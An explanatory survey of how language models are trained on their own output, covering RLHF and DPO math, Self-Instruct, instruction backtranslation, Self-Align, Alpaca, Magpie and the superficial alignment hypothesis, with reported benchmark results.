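# Self-instruction and self-rewarding language models: how models train on their own output and what they gain from it

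## What a pretrained model already holds and what later training adds

Self-instruction and self-rewarding both train a language model on text it wrote itself. In self-instruction, the model writes tasks and answers and is then trained on them. In self-rewarding, the model also grades its answers, and training moves it toward the ones with high grades. Models often follow instructions better afterwards, although no person supplied the new material. The training could have drawn out knowledge that the model already had but rarely showed, or it could have added something new. Telling which requires some background on what a language model is and what each stage of training does to it.

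### Predicting text

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $n$ tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Sampling draws a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats, so two samples from the same prompt may well disagree. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token at every step. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that this can lead to a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct one a higher overall probability. So a model has no single answer to a prompt, and it matters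 a good deal whether one looks at one response or a thousand.

Pretraining sets these probabilities. It starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, and changes them to raise the probability of each token that comes next in a very large body of text. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) that this objective counts every token equally, whatever its quality.

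Pretraining produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, which responds to a prompt by continuing it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. It has learned the fact but not the habit of answering and then stopping.

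A user can get around some of this with the prompt alone. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task. *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces a GPT-3 example in which the instruction to translate English to French is followed by "cheese =>". A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before the question, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's tests. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% zero-shot and 41.5% few-shot. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, its score rose only from 64.3% to 71.2%. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions or the answer style of WebQuestions were unfamiliar to the model. That seems right, since examples that answer other questions are unlikely to have supplied the missing facts.

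### Training a model to answer

Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of an instruction and a good response. It uses the same next-token objective as pretraining but much less text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose demonstrations went into a training set of about 13,000 prompts.

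For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, each with a better response $y_w$ and a worse response $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, $r(x, y)$. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss falls as the better response's score rises relative to the worse one's.

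Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then tunes the language model to score well with the reward model. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

in which $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta$ its weights, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from which this stage began. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from that copy. The KL divergence averages $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's own responses, so it is zero while the two models agree, and $\beta$ sets the price of disagreement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the charge. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it trained on, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring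 answer.

The best solution to this problem has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its old probability times a factor that depends on its reward. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use this to explain why training can look like a sudden leap. Suppose the starting model gives a mediocre answer a probability of one half and a good answer one in a thousand. With $\beta = 0.1$, the good answer overtakes the mediocre one once its reward is higher by $0.1 \times \ln 500$, or about 0.62. The benchmark score jumps, and yet the good answer was there from the start. A response with probability zero, on the other hand, stays at zero whatever its reward.

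The formula is an imperfect guide to real training because it describes the exact optimum for each prompt separately, while a real training step on one prompt changes the weights the model uses for every other prompt. Still, it gives a good reason to expect that training under a strong KL penalty mostly shifts probability among outputs the model could already produce.

InstructGPT's results fit that expectation. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time, so examples in the prompt closed part of the gap. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. The small model is unlikely to have learned more about the world than a model over a hundred times its size.

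Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best solution around, so that it expresses the reward through the model: $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The constant $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a preference pair and cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, where $\rho(y)$ is short for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$:

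$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and the other symbols are as before. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which the probability of the response $y$ has changed since training began. The loss falls when this ratio grows for the better response relative to the worse one, and the pairs that the model currently orders most wrongly have the most weight in the update. The loss does not depend on who decided which response was better, so either a person or a model can do it.

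### Why let a model make its own data

One reason to train models on their own output is the cost of human annotation, much of which now calls for specialists. Recruiters advertise 400 dollars an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, a company that supplies such experts, took in 614 million dollars in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models. The Mercor figures come from The Information, as summarized in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. This spending also shows that self-generated data have not replaced human data.

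A more ambitious reason for self-training is to get past the limits of human feedback. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that a reward model built from human preferences may limit the language model to human performance, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve alongside the language model. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, add that feedback may carry too little information once a model matches its supervisors. Human preferences are noisy well before that point. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. At most, this means that human graders could become a limit. A model that grades itself also has limits, and only experiments can settle whether those are higher.

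### What a model can be said to know

The claim that a model improved by drawing on its own knowledge can mean quite different things. Often the knowledge is stored facts, which a model can hold but fail to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, including two that reversed the direction of the fact. For instance, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band first played at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. When models could reason before answering, they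 recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

Some of that gap follows from the definitions, since passing one of two encoding tests is easier than passing all four questions. Pretraining also favours Wikipedia, so the near-complete coverage may not extend to obscure material. Gekhman and colleagues found a starker case. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three smaller models and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to tell right answers from wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. The researchers had to add the correct answer to the list by hand, and recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. Still, a self-training method that learns only from sampled answers has no direct way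 to reach such facts, however well it grades those answers.

Abilities differ from memorized facts. A model that adds two three-digit numbers has generally not memorized the sum. GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right with a few-shot prompt, and when Brown and colleagues searched its training data for 2,000 of the test problems, they found only 17. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked like errors in calculation. A model that can calculate may still do so unreliably, especially as the number of steps grows.

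Later training also teaches habits of format and style, such as answering the question, keeping to the requested length and stopping at the end. Lambert describes instruction tuning as largely a matter of formatting and preference training as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capability. If a benchmark accepts answers only in a certain form, a model can raise its score by learning the form, which makes it seem to have learned the subject. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore treat learning a format as a separate process, which appears as a brief early phase of training.

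### Elicitation and new learning

Elicitation means making a model reliably show knowledge or ability that it already has. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, supplies a clean example. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised a large InstructGPT model from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. No weight changed, so the ability must have been in the model beforehand. (That model had already gone through instruction tuning, but the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM showed gains of similar size.)

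New learning means gaining knowledge or ability that prompting or sampling the earlier model could not, in practice, have revealed. For example, a model trained on the minutes of a meeting held after its pretraining text was complete can name who attended, which the earlier model could have done only by luck.

The word "practicably" is needed because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, so strictly it could already produce almost anything. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within a finite budget of samples and search. An answer that turns up once in 500 tries is within reach, and training that makes it common is elicitation. A solution that needs ten steps in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance, would turn up once in ten billion tries. A method that finds and keeps good partial solutions could reach it where plain sampling would not.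 The boundary between elicitation and new learning depends on the budget, so a claim of new learning is incomplete without an account of how much sampling and search went into trying to get the same behavior from the earlier model.

Test scores before training are little help in telling a hidden ability from a missing one, because both can score zero. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information a model has to absorb. They add up the model's prediction loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, then subtract the loss the finished model would have on the same number of fresh examples. The difference, in bits, is the generalizable information that training has put into the weights. *Bits That Count* reports that, by this measure, eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level,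 and sometimes takes only a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. So few parameters cannot store much new knowledge, so the training apparently draws on what the model already has.

The source of the training text matters as much as the amount. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The loss can be identical to that of instruction tuning, but distillation can teach the student facts and methods that it would never have produced itself. The literature does not always distinguish distillation from training on a model's own output. Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement allows teacher models, provided that the loop runs without people. That is sensible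 for someone who wants to automate training, but it combines the two cases that someone tracing the source of a gain most needs to separate.

With no teacher, a model's own samples teach it remarkably little by themselves. Suppose a model answers a prompt many times and then trains to make every one of those answers more probable. The average update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

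The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction of weight change that increases a quantity fastest. The updates toward different answers cancel on average, because each answer is sampled with the probability the model already assigns it. For the model to improve, something has to differ between generating the text and training on it. The model may have generated answers with helpful examples in its prompt and then trained without them, or a filter or grade may have favored some answers over others.

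## How a model writes its own instruction data

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used few-shot prompts to have GPT-3 write its own training data, then trained it on that data to follow instructions without examples. The human contribution was 175 seed tasks, which the researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote for the project. Each seed task has an instruction and one instance, which consists of an output and, if the task needs one, an input.

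### From seed tasks to a tuned model

GPT-3 generated the task "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels," which can illustrate the whole procedure.

The procedure starts with a pool of seed tasks only. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, lists them as tasks 1 to 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks", and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". GPT-3 then continues the list, up to task 15 at most. Six of the eight instructions come from people and two from GPT-3's earlier output, a mix Wang and colleagues chose to make the new tasks more varied. GPT-3 wrote the vowel-counting instruction in a list like this.

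The program then checks that the new instruction is not too similar to one already in the pool. It uses ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order:

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a, b) = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}(a, b)}{|a| + |b|}$$

Here $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the two texts in words, and $\text{LCS}(a, b)$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both, with gaps allowed. One seed task asks for all the subsets of a set of numbers that have a given sum. Its instruction has 15 words and the vowel-counting one has 12. They share four in the same order ("given", "a", "find" and "number"), so the score is 8/27, or about 0.30. A new instruction joins the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. A copy of the vowel-counting instruction that asked for consonants instead would score 0.92 against the original and be rejected.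 The filter compares only words, so an old task in new wording can still pass. The program also drops instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process.

Next, GPT-3 identifies whether the task is a classification task, one with a small, fixed set of possible answers. The prompt contains 31 seed instructions with the correct label for each, 12 yes and 19 no. Counting vowels is not classification, so GPT-3 uses the input-first approach, which generates an input before the output. The prompt for this step shows several complete tasks, such as converting a temperature and sorting a list, followed by the new instruction. GPT-3 generates the word "hello" as the input and then the output: "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2".

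Classification tasks need a different approach because GPT-3 tends to write inputs that all have the same label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, it usually wrote a grammatical sentence, and a model trained on such data could learn to call every sentence correct. In the output-first approach, GPT-3 lists the possible labels first and then writes an input for each one. Given the label "mixed" for a sentiment task, it might write a review that praises a restaurant's food and complains about the service.

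Simple rules then remove duplicate instances, instances with the same input but different outputs, and instances whose output repeats the input, but the rules don't check whether the answers are right.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on what remained. In the example, the instruction and the word "hello" become the prompt, and training raises only the probability of the output. The layout varies across examples, sometimes with "Task:" in front or "Output:" at the end, so that the model doesn't depend on one format. Generating the data cost about $600, and the fine-tuning cost $338.

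### What GPT-3 wrote

The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. About 22% of the instructions were classification tasks. The outputs averaged 19 words. The tasks ranged from giving advice on finding an apartment to describing a video game using only verbs.

One of the researchers checked 200 instructions, each with one instance. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, and the input suited it in 79%. The output was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and all three parts were valid in 54%. GPT-3 was evidently much better at generating tasks than at completing them. In one case, it answered the question "What is your salary?" with a fragment of Python code. In another, it generated an interview in which six candidates gave lists of numbers, then gave "Highest salary" as the name of the person with the highest salary.

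Even the 54% may be too high. The paper's examples of valid data include directions for tying shoelaces that tell the reader to wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the end, which would not produce a bow. But a model can still learn the form of an answer from a wrong one, which helps to explain why training on such data works at all.

### How much the training helped

Wang and colleagues first tested the tuned model on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. They used 119 tasks that the model had not trained on and scored each response by its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer. The tuned model scored 39.9, compared with 6.8 for plain GPT-3 and 40.8 for InstructGPT-001, an early version of InstructGPT.

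The starting score is a poor measure of GPT-3's knowledge. T5-LM, an untuned model with about a sixteenth as many parameters, scored 25.7 on the same test. GPT-3 did so badly because it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text without stopping, and the test had no rule to cut it off. A good part of the 33-point gain therefore probably came from learning to answer and then stop. The self-written data still helped a little when the model had plenty of human examples. GPT-3 scored 49.5 after training on the benchmark's own training tasks, and 51.6 after training on those tasks and the self-written data.

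For a more practical test, the researchers wrote 252 new tasks of the kind users might bring, such as drafting emails and writing code. Two of the researchers graded the responses from A to D without knowing which model had produced each one. With A and B counted as acceptable, the self-instructed model came within five percentage points of InstructGPT-001, though two later InstructGPT versions did better. It also did much better than copies of GPT-3 trained on about 50,000 examples from human-made datasets.

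Training on the first benchmark's own kind of task worked better than Self-Instruct on that benchmark but worse on the 252 tasks. On each test, the model did better if its training data were more like the test. The same researchers wrote both the seeds and the 252 tasks, and the seed instructions were closer in wording to these tasks than to the public benchmark (an average ROUGE-L of 0.34 against 0.21 for the nearest match). That may have helped the self-instructed model a little.

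On the 252 tasks, adding more instructions nearly stopped improving performance after about 16,000, and on the public benchmark it stopped after a few hundred. When a stronger model, InstructGPT-003, rewrote all the outputs and GPT-3 trained on the new version, performance rose by another 10% through distillation.

Wang and colleagues expected three limits, though they did not test them directly. The method may help mostly with tasks that are common in the pretraining text, which would leave the model brittle on rare ones. It may work best with large models, which not everyone can afford to run. Training on a model's own output may also reinforce its biases, including social stereotypes. The researchers did see a small example of bias in the lopsided labels of the classification tasks.

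### Adding human text or human rules

Later methods still use machine-written data but add more from outside the model. How much of the result can be attributed to the model itself depends on what they add.

In instruction backtranslation, a model writes instructions to match text that people have already written. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started with 3,200 human-written pairs of an instruction and a response. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta, on these pairs to predict the instruction from the response. They then had it write an instruction for each of about 502,000 passages from web pages. For a passage on how to prune roses, for example, the model might write a request for advice on pruning roses.

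Many web passages make poor answers to any question. A LLaMA model trained on the 3,200 pairs in the normal direction, from instruction to answer, therefore rated each new pair on a five-point scale, and the team kept only the best. They trained on those, had the improved model rate all the new pairs again, and trained once more. The strictest cutoff left 41,821 pairs. Without this selection, adding more data brought no improvement.

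The team evaluated the resulting model, Humpback, with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an InstructGPT model. The 65-billion-parameter Humpback won 83.7% of the comparisons. Guanaco, a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 9,000 examples from the same human source as the seeds, won 71.8%. A version of Humpback built on a larger base model won 87.9%. Meta's own chat version of that base model, trained with 1.4 million human annotations, won 92.7%.

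Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, do not suggest that this method taught the model many new facts, though in principle it could, because people wrote the answers. Without examples in the prompt, the 65-billion-parameter base model scored 54.8% and Humpback scored 59.0%. Putting five examples in the prompt raised the base model's score to 63.4% without any training, about twice the gain from Humpback's training.

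Self-Align starts from human-written rules instead of text. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) wrote 16 principles for an assistant, such as being ethical and admitting what it does not know, and five worked examples of how to apply them. Together with the prompts for generating instructions, these came to fewer than 300 lines.

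The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA first wrote some 367,000 instructions using Self-Instruct. About a quarter of them came from an added procedure that prompted it for questions a language model is likely to get wrong, such as those about future events. LLaMA then answered the instructions using a prompt that contained principles and worked examples. Before each answer, it wrote a short passage of "internal thoughts" about which principles applied. In one worked example, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. In its thoughts, the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and cites the principles on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge. It then explains this limit to the user and says who was president as of 2021.

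After filtering, the team deleted the principles, the worked examples and the thoughts, and fine-tuned LLaMA on the 258,878 pairs of questions and answers that remained. This taught the model to act as if the principles were in its prompt. Sun and colleagues report that it did better on their alignment tests than the same base model with the principles actually in its prompt. Its answers were too brief, so they prompted it to write longer ones and trained the base model on those to make the final version, Dromedary.

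Dromedary's scores suggest that the rules affected its behavior more than its knowledge. In a test that asks a model to pick the better of two answers, its accuracy rose from 71% to 91% on questions about harmlessness, but by only two points each on questions about helpfulness and honesty. Sun and colleagues list the base model's incomplete and outdated knowledge as a limit of the method. They also saw Dromedary make up information, in violation of its principles.

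### Borrowing from a tuned model

Other methods get their data from a model that has already learned to follow instructions. The best-known example is Alpaca, which Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built at Stanford for less than 600 dollars. They used the 175 seeds from Self-Instruct and a simplified version of its procedure, but had text-davinci-003 write the 52,000 instructions and answers. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data.

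In a blind comparison on the Self-Instruct test tasks, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. This doesn't show that the smaller model is as capable, because the raters compared single responses to everyday requests, where style counts for a lot. Alpaca had learned text-davinci-003's style, including its short answers, but Taori and colleagues found that it made things up more often. For instance, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, when the capital is Dodoma. Alpaca's training method is based on Self-Instruct, but it is a form of distillation because Alpaca was trained on text-davinci-003's output rather than its own.

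The same is true of the dataset in *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022), made at about the same time as Self-Instruct. The team used only 15 seed examples, three per prompt, and had text-davinci-002, another instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, write 68,478 new ones. Automatic rewordings of the instructions brought the total to 240,670. In a sample of 200, 56.5% were fully correct, which is close to the Self-Instruct figure even though a tuned model wrote them. The team trained the 11-billion-parameter T5-LM on 64,000 of the generated examples and compared it with a copy trained on as many human-made examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. The model trained on human-made data scored slightly higher on that dataset's own test (54.0 against 51.9), but the one trained on machine-written data scored higher on LMentry, a test of basic language skills (42.0 against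 34.6).

Honovich and colleagues also tested how much it mattered to have a tuned model write the data, using smaller sets of 2,000 examples. When text-davinci-002 wrote both the tasks and the answers, the student model scored 48.7. When plain GPT-3 wrote the tasks and text-davinci-002 wrote the answers, the student scored 44.2. When plain GPT-3 wrote both, the score fell to 4.1. GPT-3's answers often started out correct, but it did not stop there and ran on into repetition or side topics.

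That seems to contradict Self-Instruct, which trained successfully on plain GPT-3's own answers. The difference probably lies in the prompts. Honovich and colleagues asked GPT-3 for an output without showing it any finished answers, while Wang and colleagues showed it several and cut off the text as soon as it began another task. The examples and the cut-off gave the data clean endings, and fine-tuning then taught GPT-3 to end its answers cleanly on its own. The base model could already invent tasks and often solve them, so it mostly needed outside examples of where an answer ends.

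*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) needs no seed tasks. Chat models train on conversations in which special markers show where the user's message begins and ends. The researchers gave Llama-3-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, only the marker that opens a user's message. The model continued with a plausible question, because questions had followed that marker in training. The researchers then fed the question back in the usual way and recorded the answer. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a thousand question-and-answer pairs cost about 12 cents.

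Magpie fine-tuned the Llama 3 base model of the same size on 300,000 such pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the resulting model's responses were preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's 22.7% of the time after correcting for length, compared with 22.9% for Meta's official chat model, which had trained on over ten million examples. Training on 100,000 examples that the same chat model had written by the Self-Instruct method gave only 7.2%. The smaller number of examples is unlikely to explain this gap, because training on another synthetic dataset, with 6.5 million conversations, gave just 9.1%. Magpie's model did worse on reasoning, however, scoring 52% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 72% for the official model.

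The chat model had already been through Meta's instruction and preference training, so some of what it writes may come straight from that training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested this on OLMo 2, a chat model whose training data are public. They prompted it much as Magpie does and searched the training data for the closest match to each output. Many outputs were near copies. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic problem with the same numbers and the same correct answer, and changed only the wrong options. A letter-by-letter comparison would have missed that case, and they estimate that such comparisons find less than a tenth of the copying.

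Barbero and colleagues conclude that distillation is partly an indirect way of training on the teacher's original data. Nobody outside Meta can run the same check on Llama 3, because its training data are private. Still, Magpie's success better supports the claim that a chat model retains much of its training data than the claim that a base model can do without such data.

### Instruction data in 2025 and 2026

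Alpaca's examples are still used. *AutoIndexer* (2026), which presents a model that writes text through a chain of edits, includes them in its fine-tuning mix along with several newer datasets. In larger projects, models mostly no longer write their own instruction data. Developers who publish their recipes tend to take prompts from real users or existing collections and have a strong model write the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes a mix that draws on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Its developers replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. NVIDIA did much the same for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), taking user prompts from two public collections and generating responses with openly available models by OpenAI and Alibaba.

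Models still write some of the instructions. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how teacher models made simple instructions harder by adding constraints. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA generated new multiple-choice questions from existing exam questions. A DeepSeek model answered each new question several times, and NVIDIA kept only the solutions that reached the majority answer.

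Developers also check answers far more strictly than Wang and colleagues did. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives the details for mathematics. NVIDIA started with 95,164 existing problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write several solutions to each. A third model, gpt-oss-120b, compared every solution with the known answer, and NVIDIA trained only on those it judged correct, 545,431 in all. With data of this kind for several subjects, followed by reinforcement learning, NVIDIA trained a specialist version of its model. On one set of olympiad problems, the specialist scored 92.5% and DeepSeek's model 88.0%, so a student can overtake the model that wrote its lessons. (It had started from 84.5%, and on a broad test of expert knowledge it stayed slightly behind.)

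The final stage of that project again uses a good deal of self-generated text. The main Nemotron model writes responses, and specialist models correct it by supplying a target probability for each token. NVIDIA trained many of these specialists from the main model's own checkpoints.

Some developers now include instruction data in pretraining. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a 600-million-parameter model trained from the start on synthetic text containing questions, instructions and answer formats. The researchers compared it with two otherwise identical models pretrained on Wikipedia and on educational documents. Neither of those could give a valid multiple-choice answer before instruction tuning. Even after tuning, they scored 16 to 17 points lower on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points lower on open-ended ones. The synthetic text must therefore have given the model more than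 a familiar answer format, at least at this small size.

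## What a model learns from instructions it wrote itself

Self-Instruct made GPT-3 much better at following instructions, although GPT-3 had written the training data itself and nearly half of the examples checked had a flaw. The main explanation is that the teacher, which wrote the data, and the student, which trained on it, had the same weights but different prompts.

### A teacher with examples in its prompt

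When GPT-3 wrote an answer, its prompt contained several finished tasks. When it later trained on that answer, the prompt contained only the new instruction and its input. Call the finished tasks $e$. The data come from $\pi_0(y \mid e, x)$, the original model with examples, while training changes $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the model without them. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid e, x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

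When a model trains on everything it samples from a prompt, with the same prompt in place, the average update is zero. In self-instruction, the model samples with few-shot examples in its prompt and trains without them, so the average update is not zero as long as the examples change what the model writes. The update pushes the model without the examples (the student) toward giving each answer the probability that the model with them (the teacher) gives it, so an ability that used to need a few-shot prompt becomes available without one. Wang and colleagues describe this as distillation in which the source and the target are the same model.

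This also helps explain why the flaws did so little damage. The examples share the form of an answer rather than any one error, and training most strengthens what they share. It would also strengthen an error that recurred across the examples.

If the explanation is right, a few-shot prompt should give the untuned model much of the same gain. Wang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't test this, because it gave plain GPT-3 no examples. Humpback's exam results fit the explanation, since five examples in the prompt helped the base model more than the training did. Dromedary's results fit less well, because it outperformed its base model when the base model had the principles in its prompt. A trained model can evidently outperform the prompted model that generated its data, perhaps because the researchers filtered the data before training.

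Before tuning, GPT-3 rambled when given instructions without examples, but the same model wrote the training data when its prompt included examples. Its rambling is therefore only weak evidence that it couldn't already follow instructions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list the usual failures of untuned models: they repeat the question, invent further questions, add background, or answer in an unhelpful way. A web page could plausibly continue in any of these ways after a question.

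Wang and colleagues described two extreme views of their result. The first is that human feedback is indispensable because models must learn things that pretraining did not teach them. The second is that models already know instructions well from pretraining, and some other process could replace the feedback. They guessed that the truth was closer to the second, especially for large models.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

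A few months later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) stated that guess more strongly and named it the superficial alignment hypothesis. It says that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches the model which formats to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for that later training.

They tested this by tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. Three quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65%. LIMA also generally beat a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. It could hold a conversation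 even though its training data contained none, and adding 30 sample dialogues made it much better at this.

Ties count in LIMA's favor in these figures, so the workers preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases. The prompts were also mostly requests for things like advice and explanations, where a good style helps an answer a lot.

The thousand examples do not need to be especially good. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers, most of which GPT-3.5 Turbo had given a middling 3.5 out of 5 for quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on them won 46.3% of comparisons with one tuned on LIMA's data and lost 28.3%. The two models wrote answers of similar length, so a preference by GPT-4 for long answers is unlikely to explain the result.

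Another argument for the hypothesis is that tuning needs to change very little of the model. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices with less than 1% as many parameters. The experiments in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained at most 100 parameters. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their tuned versions and found that, in a 32-billion-parameter model, the internal representations stayed almost the same until the last few layers.

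The same researchers also found that training only the middle layers raised accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, to 37.5%, compared with 28% for standard LoRA. So the layers that change most in ordinary tuning are not the ones where changes help most.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing existing models without training them further. Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The exceptions were mostly words of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" was also the base model's first choice.

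Lin and colleagues then wrote a fixed prompt, called URIAL, with general instructions and three examples in the style of a polite assistant. With this prompt, strong base models matched or beat their officially tuned versions on a test of helpfulness, factual accuracy, safety and three other qualities.

The token counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the base model received the chat model's opening words each time, and the two models differed most at the start of an answer. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) add in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which of the other 5% to change, and how, could still be very hard.

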